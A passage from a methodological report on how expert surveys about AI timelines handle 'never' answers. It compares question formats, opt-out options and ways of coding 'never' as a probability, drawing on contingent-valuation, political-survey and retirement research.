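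*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a survey of machine-learning researchers conducted in 2019 and early 2020, reports that the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter. That figure appears to be a mistake. It comes from a statistical model of the logarithm of the number of years, in which the format has a coefficient of −0.570. Since e^−0.57 is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long, or 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues also caution that none of the model's results would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. Still, four surveys now show an effect in the same direction.

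The two formats work very differently for someone who doubts HLMI will ever come. A computer-vision researcher who gives it a 5% chance of ever existing can honestly enter 1%, 2% and 3% for the three dates. If she is asked for years instead, she has to type "never" three times, leave the boxes empty, or make up years.

Very small percentages were common in 2016. The median probability that all occupations would be automatable was 0% within 10 years and 0.01% within 20. Because 0% is the lowest possible answer, at least half of the group must have entered it for 10 years. The question had 97 responses across the two formats, so roughly 24 or more were zeros. AI Impacts also asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and at least half of those who supplied percentages gave it a 0% chance within 20 years.

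Most of the people who gave these zeros probably did not mean "never". By 50 years ahead, the median for every occupation had risen to 3%, so at least half of the group thought that full automation might happen by then. A zero for 2036 is little evidence of what someone expected by 2136, and the form did not ask about any date that late.

The fixed-years format also confuses some people. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers because the probabilities fell over time, though a milestone can't be less likely to have happened by a later date. They discarded another 117 because the three percentages added up to 100 and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. Some of these people probably thought they had to divide 100% among the three dates, which would leave nothing for later dates or "never". The 672 discarded answers were under 4% of the total but far outnumbered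 the typed "never" answers about HLMI.

Sceptics who make up a year because they find no "never" box can explain at most part of why the fixed-probabilities format produces earlier dates. In 2016, the median probability that machines would drive trucks within 50 years was 95%, so hardly anyone thought they never would. Yet the format also changed the answers about truck drivers, and it changed those about retail salespeople even more. Zhang and colleagues list the cause as a question for future research.

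### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues also varied the milestone, randomly assigning some respondents to a question about HLMI, which covers every task, and others to one about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. In 2023, however, the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

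In 2016, the difference was even more striking among people who supplied percentages. Two groups drawn from the same researchers were asked how likely AI was to reach a milestone within 20 years. The median answer was 10% in the group asked about AI doing every task and 0.01% in the group asked about every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the order of the questions may be part of the reason. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked people in the occupations group to estimate dates for four particular jobs, then to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, and then to give a date for all jobs. Having just thought of the hardest case, they probably based the final date on it. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or science (77), so many of them had their own line of work in mind.

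The HLMI question, which asked about tasks, was also the only one with an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. An expert who expects a war to end AI research for good could therefore answer 2050 for tasks and "never" for occupations without contradiction.

The wording may have affected typed "never" answers too. Judging from the means in Adamczewski's reanalysis, in 2023 about three of 390 people typed "never" for a 50% chance of full automation, and none of the 875 did for HLMI. If the wording made no difference, all three would be in the smaller group only about 3% of the time ((390 / 1,265)³). This suggests that the wording mattered, but the counts are tiny and are estimates.

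Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier milestone than the 2016 survey, which had asked about every task. Their new respondents gave dates for when machines would do "almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" that matter economically, and do them better than the median person paid for that work. The new wording removes one good reason to answer "never", which is that machines might never manage a few of the tasks. It seems to have had little effect on the dates. The 50% date was 2060, compared with 2058 when the team applied the same method to the 2016 answers. The surveys were three years apart, so a real change of opinion could have hidden an effect of the wording.

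### When the form has no place for "never"

A survey about a different milestone provides the clearest evidence of what sceptics do without a "never" option. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience (perceiving or feeling things from its own point of view). About half gave the probability that this would happen by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and could not select "never". Both groups also estimated the probability that no AI system will ever have subjective experience.

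The median answer to this extra question was 10% and the mean was 29%. At least a quarter of the 520 people who answered it gave 50% or more.

Someone who sees a 50% chance that a milestone will never be reached cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance of reaching it is 90%. If such people were spread evenly between the question formats, about 60 of the roughly 250 researchers who supplied years held this view. But the published results include a 90% year for 239 of those 250. Even if all eleven missing answers came from this group, about 50 of its members must have named a year that contradicted their own view of how likely "never" was.

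They may have chosen remote years as a substitute. A quarter of the years given for 90% were 2175 or later, and the team had already discarded any from 9999 onwards. But a reader who sees 2300 in the data will take it as a forecast. Some people who wrote 50% for "never" may instead have meant that they had no idea, which would make the contradiction less serious.

Dreksler and colleagues warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made the dates too early. Any such effect seems to have been concentrated in the answers about high probabilities. People who supplied years gave a median of 2100 for a 90% chance, while those who supplied percentages gave only 70% for the same year. When the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the 50% dates, it found no significant difference between the formats. One would expect this pattern if many respondents put something like 20%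 on never, because they could honestly name a year for a 50% chance but not for a 90% chance.

The extra question also separates "never" from "late", which the AI Impacts forms cannot do. On average, people who supplied percentages gave a 61% chance by 2100 and a 29% chance of never, which left about 10% for dates after 2100. "Never" therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the 39% that they did not assign to dates up to 2100.

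This proportion may not hold for HLMI. Most of the researchers thought that an AI could match a skilled human at each of 13 demanding activities, such as writing a bestseller or serving as a therapist, without having subjective experience. They could therefore be confident of HLMI and still put 90% on AI never having it. Subjective experience is also harder to verify. The median researcher gave a 60% chance that people would be able to tell whether an AI system had it, so disbelief in the concept may account for more of the doubt than it would for a milestone about jobs.

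### Letting people say that they can't answer

An opt-out option gives people who have no estimate, or who object to the question, an alternative to "never". In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues did not offer one for the date of HLMI, but they did include "I don't understand" in two other parts. One part was about 11 worrying scenarios, such as AI helping dangerous groups to make weapons. Between 2 and 22 of about 1,345 people chose the option for each scenario, or at most 1.6%. The other part was about traits that AI systems might have in 2043, and between 2 and 18 of about 660 people chose it for each trait, or at most 3%.

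Dreksler and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer to many of their questions about ethics and policy. Between 0% and about 8% of the AI researchers chose it, depending on the question. When the researchers were asked whether an activity requires subjective experience, between 2% and 7% chose it.

These shares are small, but typed "never" answers are even rarer. If 3% of the 875 people who gave years for HLMI had chosen an opt-out, that would have been 26 people, compared with about four who typed "never" for a 90% chance. The share choosing an opt-out could well be higher than 3%, because naming a year for HLMI is harder than rating how worrying a scenario is.

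People can still skip a question that has no opt-out. Of the 524 people who responded to Zhang and colleagues, 214 (41%) gave no usable forecast because they had not answered the forecasting questions. They can't all be counted as refusing to guess, because a technical error had removed some questions from part of the surveys, and the team sent a corrected version months later. Two other people gave answers that the team found unintelligible. A short list of reasons for not answering would have made both groups much easier to interpret.

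A survey's opt-out answers can disappear when other people quote its results. The NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language technology, let respondents answer "question is ill-posed". One of its statements was that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. These figures add up to 100%, so they don't include anyone who rejected the question.

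### Scepticism without a date

Some recent surveys avoid the problem by not asking for dates. In mid-2024, O’Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who responded, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose "neither".

The 24% who disagreed that AGI is inevitable are not necessarily the people who would have ticked "never", though O'Donovan and colleagues call them "AGI non-believers" when reporting other results. "Inevitable" is a very strong word. A researcher who gives AGI a 90% chance, and thinks that governments could still prevent it, should disagree with the statement, so the 24% includes an unknown number of people who expect AGI.

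Those who disagreed probably include some objectors as well. When the team asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, 10% of those who disagreed mentioned hype, compared with 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable. Someone tired of exaggerated claims might reject the statement because it sounds like one, which would be close to a protest answer. But nine in ten of those who disagreed named some other worry.

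"Neither" is even harder to interpret. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined because the term is so contested. A respondent could choose "neither" because they were undecided, had never thought about it, or considered the term empty. Compared with a "never" box, the statement puts some people who cannot answer into a separate category, but it doesn't distinguish their reasons.

The AAAI, the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled in 2016, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. The survey asked about a method, scaling up current approaches, and 76% thought this was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Two-thirds of the respondents came from academia, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Although the headline mentions language models, the question was about current AI approaches in general.

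A person can be among the 76% who doubted scaling and still expect AGI by 2040, as long as they think it will take new ideas. Many respondents seem to have had such ideas in mind. According to The Decoder, more than 60% thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would work with explicit symbols and rules. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% of respondents (76 + 60 − 100) both doubted scaling and thought a different design was necessary. Some of them may also have doubted that anyone would ever build such a system.

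This question probably reduced the number of "never" answers. People who doubt AGI because of the current methods, as many of Gates's interviewees did, could say so without making a prediction about the next few centuries. The question's weakness is that the meaning of "current approaches" keeps changing. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models trained to reason step by step were still new, and its respondents were judging the methods of that time.

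### Fewer "never" answers, or the same doubts in another form

The table shows how respondents could express "never" in surveys and interviews that asked when, or whether, AI would reach a milestone.

| Survey | Milestone | How respondents could express "never" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth poll, 2006 | Simulating intelligence, or understanding the brain well enough to simulate thought | Listed option | 14% to 41%, depending on the question |
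| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions (HLMI) | Box under each probability | 1.2% at 10%, 4.1% at 50%, 16.5% at 90% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Superintelligence | Listed option | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019–20 | Over 90% of tasks | By typing it, if at all | Unknown |
| Gates, 2022 | AGI | By saying it in an interview | 31% at some point |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023, years | Every task (HLMI) | By typing it | None at 50%, about 0.5% at 90% |
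| Grace and colleagues, 2023, percentages | Every task (HLMI) | Only as low percentages | Cannot be separated from late dates |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | Subjective experience | As a probability, in a separate question | Median 10%, mean 29% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | As part of the probability that AGI will not come by 2100 | Median 20% for "later or never" |

"Never" was a common answer where respondents could tick it or say it, and almost absent where they had to type it. But the surveys also differ in their milestones, respondents and dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents answered ten years before those of Grace and colleagues, and AI improved greatly in between. Some of the fall in "never" answers, from 16.5% to 0.5%, probably reflects a real change in opinion, even though the later milestone was harder. AI Impacts could measure the effect of a "never"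 box by adding one for a random half of its respondents.

When a change in the question makes "never" answers disappear, we can check whether people's beliefs changed by looking for the same doubt in their other answers. Dreksler and colleagues gave people no way to select "never" when asking for dates, but the same respondents gave "never" an average probability of 29% a few questions away. Without the option, sceptics express the same belief by giving a remote year or leaving the answer blank. When asked for percentages at fixed dates, they express it as a low number.

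Changing the milestone can do more than that. In 2016, people asked about occupations were more doubtful than people asked about tasks, both when they gave years (90 years compared with 40 for a 50% chance) and when they gave percentages (0.01% compared with 10% at 20 years). Because the difference appeared in both formats, it can't be a matter of labels. The people asked about occupations were imagining something harder, so a milestone that sounds easier should produce fewer sincere "never" answers as well as earlier dates.

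Opt-out options should reduce "never" in a third way, by removing answers that were not forecasts. None of these AI surveys has tested this by offering a random half of respondents an opt-out on a date question, although researchers in other fields have run such experiments. Until someone does, the most informative design is the one Dreksler and colleagues used, which asks separately for the probability of never. It would be better if respondents who are asked for a year could also select "never", because researchers could then check their answers to the two questions against each other.

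## Protest and no-opinion answers in other fields

Economists who use contingent valuation have to interpret answers of zero, much as readers of AI surveys have to interpret "never". In this method, which dates from the 1960s, they describe something without a market price, such as cleaner air or a wetland, and ask people what they would pay for it. Some people answer zero because the wetland is worth nothing to them. Others value it but object to the tax that would fund it, or to putting a price on nature at all. Economists call this second kind of answer a protest zero.

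### Asking people why they answered zero

Researchers usually identify protest zeros by asking people why they won't pay, then classifying each reason as a true zero or a protest. *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia* describes a survey in which 353 of 645 people (55%) would not contribute to a fund for threatened birds. When the researchers asked why, 131 said they could not afford it, 112 already gave to another cause, 20 supported bird conservation in other ways, and one already gave to a bird fund. The researchers counted all of these as true zeros. They counted the 39 people who would not donate to any such fund as protesters. Even if the remaining 50 people who refused were also protesting, protests made up only 25% of the refusals.

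Protests are often more common than that. Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, cite several studies in which protests make up 50% to 73% of the zeros. Meyerhoff and Liebe (2010), in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation*, compared 254 samples from 157 studies. On average, about 18% of all answers in a sample were protests, and the highest share was 59%.

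We can't apply these percentages to AI surveys. People often object to a payment question because they oppose a new tax or a higher bill, and AI experts face neither when they name a date. The 18% average is also higher than the total share of "never" answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, even at the 90% level.

Researchers who question only the people who answer zero can miss most of the objectors. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked 1,335 people in Germany how much more they would pay for food from better-treated animals, such as eggs from farms that did not kill male chicks on their first day. They collected reasons from almost everyone, including people who named a price. In all, 32.3% gave a protest reason, but only 8.7% gave one and answered zero, so almost three-quarters of the objectors had named a price.

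Some respondents to AI surveys also object to the question without answering "never". Tijn van der Zant, for example, criticised Müller and Bostrom's question but expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this century. Organisers should therefore ask everyone for reasons, including people who give a year. If people who give a year objected just as often as people who answer "never", an objection would be poor evidence that someone's "never" was insincere.

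### Disputes about sorting and deleting

Researchers don't agree on which reasons for answering zero count as protests. Most of the studies that Rankin and Robinson reviewed treat being unable to pay as a true zero, but one treats it as a protest. When people said they found it hard to put a price on something, one team counted their answers as true zeros and others counted them as protests.

The bird survey shows how much these choices can matter. Someone who already gives to another cause may still value birds. If the researchers had counted those 112 people as protesters, protests could have made up as much as 57% of the refusals instead of at most 25%. Their decision not to is defensible, because how much people will pay for birds depends on what else they want to do with their money. But readers need to know about it, and Meyerhoff and Liebe found that most studies don't adequately report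 how they identified protesters and handled their answers.

*Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation* (Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues, 1999) describes a disagreement about what counts as a protest. On one view, the definition depends on whether the researcher thinks of the survey as a referendum or a market. Someone who votes against protecting a wetland because they dislike the tax has cast a valid vote if the survey is a referendum, but if it is a market, their answer doesn't show what the wetland is worth to them.

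Once researchers have identified the protesters, they usually delete them because they assume that protesters' answers don't reflect what they really value. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen warn in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* (2014) that this biases the sample if some kinds of people protest more than others. One study found that deleting protesters skewed the results towards people with higher incomes and people who favoured paying for the environment. An American expert panel that included the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow worried that deletion could leave only "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts".

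Rankin and Robinson recommend comparing protesters with people who named a price, and publishing results both with and without the protesters if the groups differ. Researchers can also replace each protest with plausible amounts, based on the answers of similar people who didn't protest. This works only if protesters value the good about as much as those people do.

Müller and Bostrom left out every "never" when they calculated their median dates. This is like surveying people on how much they would pay for something, then averaging the answers after deleting every zero, including those from people who really wouldn't pay.

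### A follow-up question for "never"

An AI survey could include a similar follow-up question that asks respondents to choose from a list of reasons. The table matches reasons for paying nothing with similar reasons, invented for this report, for answering "never".

| Reason for paying nothing | How valuation researchers classify it | Similar reason for "never" | What "never" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
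| The good doesn't matter to me | True zero | Machines will always lack some of the abilities needed | Considered never |
| It is unfair to ask me to pay | Protest | Surveys shouldn't ask researchers for dates | Protest answer |
| This is a moral question, and money can't settle it | Protest | Nobody could measure whether machines had reached this milestone | Disbelief in the concept |
| The question is too difficult, or I need more information | Protest in several studies, true zero in one | I have no estimate | Refusal to guess |
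| The project won't work | Protest in one agricultural study | Researchers won't find a method that works | Considered never |

The last row shows where the comparison fails. Payment questions measure preferences, and respondents are supposed to imagine that the project succeeds, so someone who answers zero because they expect it to fail hasn't said what success would be worth to them. But date questions are meant to measure beliefs, including whether respondents expect researchers to succeed. An organiser who copied the agricultural study's rule would discard some of the most sincere "never" answers as protests.

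Researchers also learn less from a protest "never" than from a protest zero. By definition, someone who gives a protest zero values the good at more than zero. An expert who ticks "never" to annoy the organisers could believe anything about HLMI, including that it will never come.

People can also have several reasons at once. Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *‘When to take “no” for an answer’?*, cite an argument that people who can't afford to pay may also object to the scheme. Experts who answer "never" can have several reasons too, so designers of AI surveys should let them tick more than one and then ask which ones would change their answer if removed.

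Atkinson and colleagues tried to reduce protest answers with written appeals in two experiments. In one, they asked people in Britain how much extra income tax they would pay to protect tropical wildlife. Some respondents also read about half a page of text urging them to set aside any worries about corruption and weak institutions in developing countries. In the other, customers of Thames Water read a similar appeal to set aside their feelings about water companies and the government when considering whether to pay more for a reliable supply. Both appeals cut protest zeros by about a third.

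Atkinson and colleagues warn that the new answers are still questionable, because someone who gives in to an appeal may name a small sum just to be cooperative.

An AI survey could ask respondents to set aside their opinion of the organisers or to accept a definition they consider crude, but it could not ask them to set aside their doubts about the technology without removing considered "never" answers along with the protests. Müller and Bostrom asked critics to take part, but not to put their criticism aside when choosing an answer.

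Twenty people in Frey and Pirscher's survey entered extreme amounts such as 9,999,999. If a person's comments confirmed that they simply meant "a lot" and contained no protest, Frey and Pirscher lowered the number to the highest realistic amount in the survey, 30 or 100 euros depending on the product. Grace and colleagues also replaced each typed "never" with a number, but most of their respondents had no comment box to explain what they meant.

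### Experiments with "don't know"

Political scientists have studied what happens when a survey lets people decline to answer. In 1979, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported that many people were "floaters", who choose "don't know" if the survey offers it but otherwise give an opinion. They admitted that they understood little about floaters.

A floater might have no real opinion and guess when pressed, in which case offering "don't know" removes empty answers. Or they might have an opinion but choose "don't know" to avoid the effort of working it out. In 2002, the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues argued for the second explanation, using face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. They found that offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

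In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested this advice again with an online survey of 4,810 Americans. They asked respondents whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered "don't know" to a random half. Everyone could also skip questions.

| | "Don't know" offered | "Don't know" not offered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers requested | 19,240 | 19,240 |
| "Don't know" or skipped | 2,868 (15%) | 10 (0.05%) |

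People who would have chosen "don't know" therefore almost never skipped the question when that option was missing. So the 96% answer rate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey doesn't show that 96% of those asked had an estimate.

The share choosing "don't know" also varied by subject. It was between about 6% and 13% for six of the policies, 20% for cutting capital gains tax, and 38.5% for the estate tax, a federal tax on large inheritances. A majority wanted to abolish the estate tax when "don't know" was not an option, but "don't know" was the most common answer when it was. One participant, who had to answer the estate tax question again without the option, wrote that the new answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

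To find out whether floaters were guessing, Elkjær and Wlezien looked at the people who knew least about politics. If people guess between two options, they should split about evenly and pull the group towards 50–50. This happened on the estate tax, where support for keeping it among the least informed was close to 50% without a "don't know" option and 39% with one. The least informed also moved in the predicted direction on four of the other seven policies, though not always by a statistically significant amount. Across all respondents and all eight policies, the average shift was only about one percentage point and could have been chance.

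On the five policies where the least informed seemed to guess, offering a no-opinion option hardly changed the balance of opinion among the best informed, although some of them chose it. Elkjær and Wlezien think many of these people had opinions but chose it to save effort, as Krosnick predicted. Both explanations therefore seem right, for different people and different questions.

It's hard to say which group AI researchers resemble. They know far more about AI than most people, but may know little about when HLMI will arrive. A "don't know" option would leave better forecasts if it mostly attracted researchers with no estimate, but would lose useful answers if it mostly attracted busy researchers who could have produced one. Few people have chosen an opt-out in other AI surveys, but most of those questions did not ask for a date.

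The test for guessing would also have to change. Guesses between "support" and "oppose" tend towards the middle, but a list of years with a "never" box has no obvious middle. An organiser could instead offer "don't know" to a random half of respondents and check whether fewer of them answer "never". If the share answering "never" fell from Müller and Bostrom's 16.5% at the 90% level to 10%, the organiser would need about 420 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

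A fall in "never" answers would not by itself prove that the missing ones were refusals to guess, because people with a considered view might have chosen "don't know" as the quicker option. The organiser could check by asking everyone who chose "don't know" for a best guess on a later page. People who then immediately answer "never" probably already held that view, while people who pick a year or still refuse probably did not.

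### Reading 0, 50 and 100

People with no idea don't always choose the most negative answer. In several surveys that asked people to write in the probability of an unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer, suspiciously many answered 50. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which this excess vanished when respondents had a scale with marked options instead of a blank. Some people had apparently written 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as in "who knows?". *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examines how analysts could redistribute the excess 50s.

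People who have no estimate may therefore answer differently depending on the question format. The hypothetical database researcher who ticked "never" because he had no estimate might write 50% if asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years. The first answer looks like deep scepticism and the second like moderate optimism, though neither is a forecast. Extra 50% answers would have raised the 30% median in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, so they can't explain why people who gave percentages were more doubtful than people who gave years.

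The same habit could have inflated the probabilities that Dreksler and colleagues collected for AI never having subjective experience. If 52 of the 520 people who answered wrote 50% because they had no idea, excluding them would lower the average probability of "never" from 29% to about 27%. AI researchers work with probabilities, so the habit is probably less common among them than among the general public.

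Answers of 0% and 100% are often rounded. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Manski and Molinari (2010) found strong evidence of rounding in answers to the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people. They suggested using a person's other answers to estimate how coarsely they round. A 0 from someone who answers every question with 0, 50 or 100 might mean anything up to 25%, while a 0 from someone who also gives answers such as 2 and 97 probably means less than half a percent.

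Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, applied this idea to the same survey from 2002 to 2014. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5% did the opposite. People's rounding habits were fairly stable from one wave of the survey to the next but differed between subjects such as health and the economy. Giustinelli and colleagues therefore inferred each person's rounding separately for each subject, then replaced every answer with a range.

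Anyone with AI Impacts' anonymised data could do the same for people who gave percentages, because each person gave several. A 0% for HLMI within 10 years is more likely to be precise if the person wrote 1% or 2% elsewhere than if they used only multiples of ten. But even a precise 0% could mean either "never" or a date more than 10 years away.

A typed "never" isn't a number, so it can't be rounded in the same way, but it can be shorthand for a very late date. Here too, a person's other answers may help show which they meant. Someone who types 300 years for one milestone and "never" for another seems willing to give large numbers, so their "never" is probably literal, whereas someone whose numbers all stay within 50 years may type "never" for anything later. This would help to interpret individual answers, but there are too few typed "never" answers to estimate how common each meaning is.

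### People who say they will never retire

Surveys about retirement also collect "never" answers. AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 23% of adults aged 50 or over who had not retired expected they never would. Of those who had retired, 31% said they had stopped working earlier than they wanted. But these were different people, so the two figures can't show how many of the 23% will keep working. Researchers would have to survey the same people again years later to find out.

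Researchers have compared expected and actual retirement ages for workers who name an age. Gorry and Leganza (2024), in *How do life events affect retirement timing*, cite a study of older workers in which the gap between the two ages had a standard deviation of three to six years. Illness, job losses and family changes can all disrupt retirement plans. This figure is of little use for understanding people who answer "never", because they give no expected age to compare with their actual retirement age.

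Even a follow-up question would need to define retirement. Gustman and Steinmeier (2000), in *Retirement Outcomes in the Health and Retirement Study*, found that the measured pattern of retirement sometimes changes substantially with the definition. Maestas (2010), in *Back to Work*, found that at least 26% of retirees go back to work, and that the vast majority of them had expected to. A woman who plans to leave her job at 65 and start another at 67 could reasonably say she will never retire, though many researchers would count her as retired at 66. Similarly, two AI experts could expect the same machines to exist in 2050 but disagree about whether those machines count as HLMI.

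A worker's "never" about retirement is partly a decision, or a complaint about not being able to afford to stop. An AI expert has little control over whether HLMI arrives, so their "never" must express a belief if it is a forecast at all. Researchers can eventually check every worker's answer, because every working life ends, but they can only disprove an expert's "never" about HLMI, not confirm it.

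Researchers can still ask the same experts again. An expert who answers "never" in one survey and 2060 in another a year later may not have held a settled belief the first time, or may have learned something from the year's progress in AI. A second survey after two or three weeks would be a better test, because less would have happened in between to change an expert's mind.

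## Whether "never" should count as probability that the event never happens

Few organisers survey the same experts twice, so an analyst usually has one "never" from each sceptic. The analyst can treat it as a 100% probability that the milestone will never arrive, treat it as a lower probability, or leave it out.

Let F(*t*) be the probability that the milestone has happened by year *t*, and let *p* be the probability on never. (Here *p* is the probability that the milestone never arrives, not the probability that it does.) As *t* gets later, F(*t*) rises and then levels off:

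F(*t*) → 1 − *p*

If *p* is the probability that the event never happens, the curve for the chance that it has happened by a given year levels off at 80% when *p* is 20% and stays at zero when *p* is 100%. An analyst who counts "never" as certainty therefore records a 0% chance that the event happens by 2050, by 2500 or by any later year.

### Four premises

The argument for entering *p* = 100% needs four premises:

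1. The expert already had a belief about whether machines would reach the milestone.
2. The answer "never" reports that belief.
3. The milestone is clear enough that machines will either reach it or not.
4. The expert is certain.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. But each of the four meanings of "never" conflicts with one of them, or can do.

| Meaning of "never" | Premise that fails | What the analyst can say about *p* |
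|---|---|---|
| Refusal to guess | The expert already had a belief | The expert has no *p* to report |
| Protest answer | The answer reports the belief | It could be anything from 0% to 100% |
| Disbelief in the concept | The milestone is clear enough to happen or not | It may be 100%, but only because of the wording |
| Considered never | The expert is certain (true of some, false of others) | It is above 50% |

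Many respondents may not have had much of a belief to report. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much thought people had previously given to when something like HLMI would arrive, and only 7.6% said "a great deal". People can believe things they have hardly thought about, but those beliefs may not last. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about subjective experience in machines, and warn that limited prior reflection may have made the researchers' answers less stable.

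It is also doubtful that people who answer "never" are certain. The researchers in that survey rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 52% on average, close to the point labelled "somewhat confident". If someone answers "never" because they think there is a 60% chance that HLMI will never exist, an analyst who records the answer as 100% overstates that person's *p* by 40 percentage points.

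If respondents mean "never" literally, counting it as a 100% probability that the event never happens overstates that probability by at most ten points when they answer "never" for the 10% level. The overstatement can be almost 90 points when they answer "never" only for the 90% level.

When one of the premises fails, the analyst loses the reason for entering 100% for *p*, but would need a different reason to enter a low value such as 5%.

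### When "never" is true because of the wording

Someone asked when London will be finished can truthfully answer "never", because "finished" doesn't describe anything that happens to a city. A builder therefore can't use the answer to estimate how many homes London will add by 2050.

Experts who disbelieve in the concept may answer a milestone question the same way. The invented philosopher, for example, thinks nobody could ever list "every task". If he is right, the statement "machines can do every task" will not be true in any year, so F(*t*) is always zero and *p* is 100%. One could also argue that a statement without a clear meaning is neither true nor false, in which case he has no *p*. In both cases, his answer contains no information about what machines will do, and he may still expect them to do all the jobs on a list of 500 by 2045.

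Suppose 10 of 100 experts think like him and the other 90 put an average of 5% on never. If an analyst counts each of the 10 as 100% on never, the average is 14.5% ((10 × 100 + 90 × 5) / 100). Ten of those 14.5 percentage points come from experts whose answers were about a definition. A government that read the figure as the chance that machines will never replace most workers would be mistaken, even though every expert answered truthfully.

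Müller and Bostrom tried to prevent this by avoiding the phrase "human-level intelligence", which they thought elusive and likely to produce resistance. The Forecasting Research Institute went further in 2026 by asking whether its own panel would agree that AGI exists, which a count of votes can settle. The philosopher could think "AGI" is an empty term and still give a 70% chance that most of the panel will one day apply it to some machine.

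His other 30% would then be an ordinary forecast, but of what panel members will say. They might agree too early because of a fashionable product, or still refuse to agree after machines had met every part of the definition. This drawback seems acceptable in a question that people with his objection can answer.

### The case for counting every "never"

Leaving out respondents who answer "never" makes the group look more confident that the milestone will arrive, and usually makes its forecast dates earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may already contain too many optimists. Deleting sceptics who did reply would make that worse.

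This is a good reason to keep the sceptics who answered "never" in the sample, but not to enter a 100% probability that the event never happens for each of them. The analyst could enter 80%, or a range, and the sceptics' answers would still pull the average in the right direction.

Second-guessing respondents also invites bias. An analyst who expects AGI by 2035 will easily believe that people wrote "never" out of irritation. The analyst probably won't ask whether the people who wrote 2035 were guessing, though some of them surely were. According to this argument, if other answers are taken as written, "never" should be too.

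The danger is greatest when analysts sort the answers themselves after seeing the results. It is much smaller if all respondents, including those who name a year, pick their reasons from a list, and the analysts publish in advance how they will treat each reason. Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 survey and its analysis, so they could easily have included such a rule.

Counting "never" as a 100% probability that the event never happens is also an interpretation. An expert who types a year beside 50% has stated a probability, but one who picks "never" from a list of dates has not, so the 100% comes from the analyst.

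Counting every "never" as a 100% probability that the event never happens would probably not make up for the sceptics who name a year on forms without a "never" box, as about 50 of the researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey seem to have done. The two errors could offset each other, but they are unlikely to be the same size. Only about four of the 875 people who gave years for HLMI in 2023 typed "never" for a 90% chance. Entering 100% for all four would add less than half a percentage point to the group's average probability that HLMI never happens. If one in ten of the others was a hidden sceptic who put that probability at 50%, the average would be missing about five points.

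### What analysts have done with "never"

Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" from their averages. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also excluded it in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2018, they asked people at three AI conferences how many years it would take before machines could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The form had blanks for years but no "never" box, so they took any answer above 5,000 years to mean "never" and discarded it.

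Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 (9%) gave at least one such answer. All 15 did so for the questions about 99% of tasks, but only five did for the easiest milestone, 50% of tasks. Some of the 15 confirmed in a comment box that they meant the milestone would never happen or was impossible, so the rule fits their answers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for the years by which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and one remote answer was enough to put someone among the 15 counted as believing it would never happen. That count could be wrong about some of them. A person who answered 30 years, 100 years and 10,000 years would have been included, despite thinking the milestone as likely as not within a century.

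AI Impacts kept "never" in its analysis by converting it to a date. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced it with the latest year any other respondent had given, so its value depended on how extreme that respondent's answer was. In 2023, they used 100,000,000 years instead, and the exact number made no difference to the results.

Strictly, both replacements give *p* = 0, since they mean the milestone will arrive eventually. But a 50% date 100 million years away looks the same as "never" on a graph that ends in 2100. It may still affect the results differently, depending on the curve the analysts fit to it.

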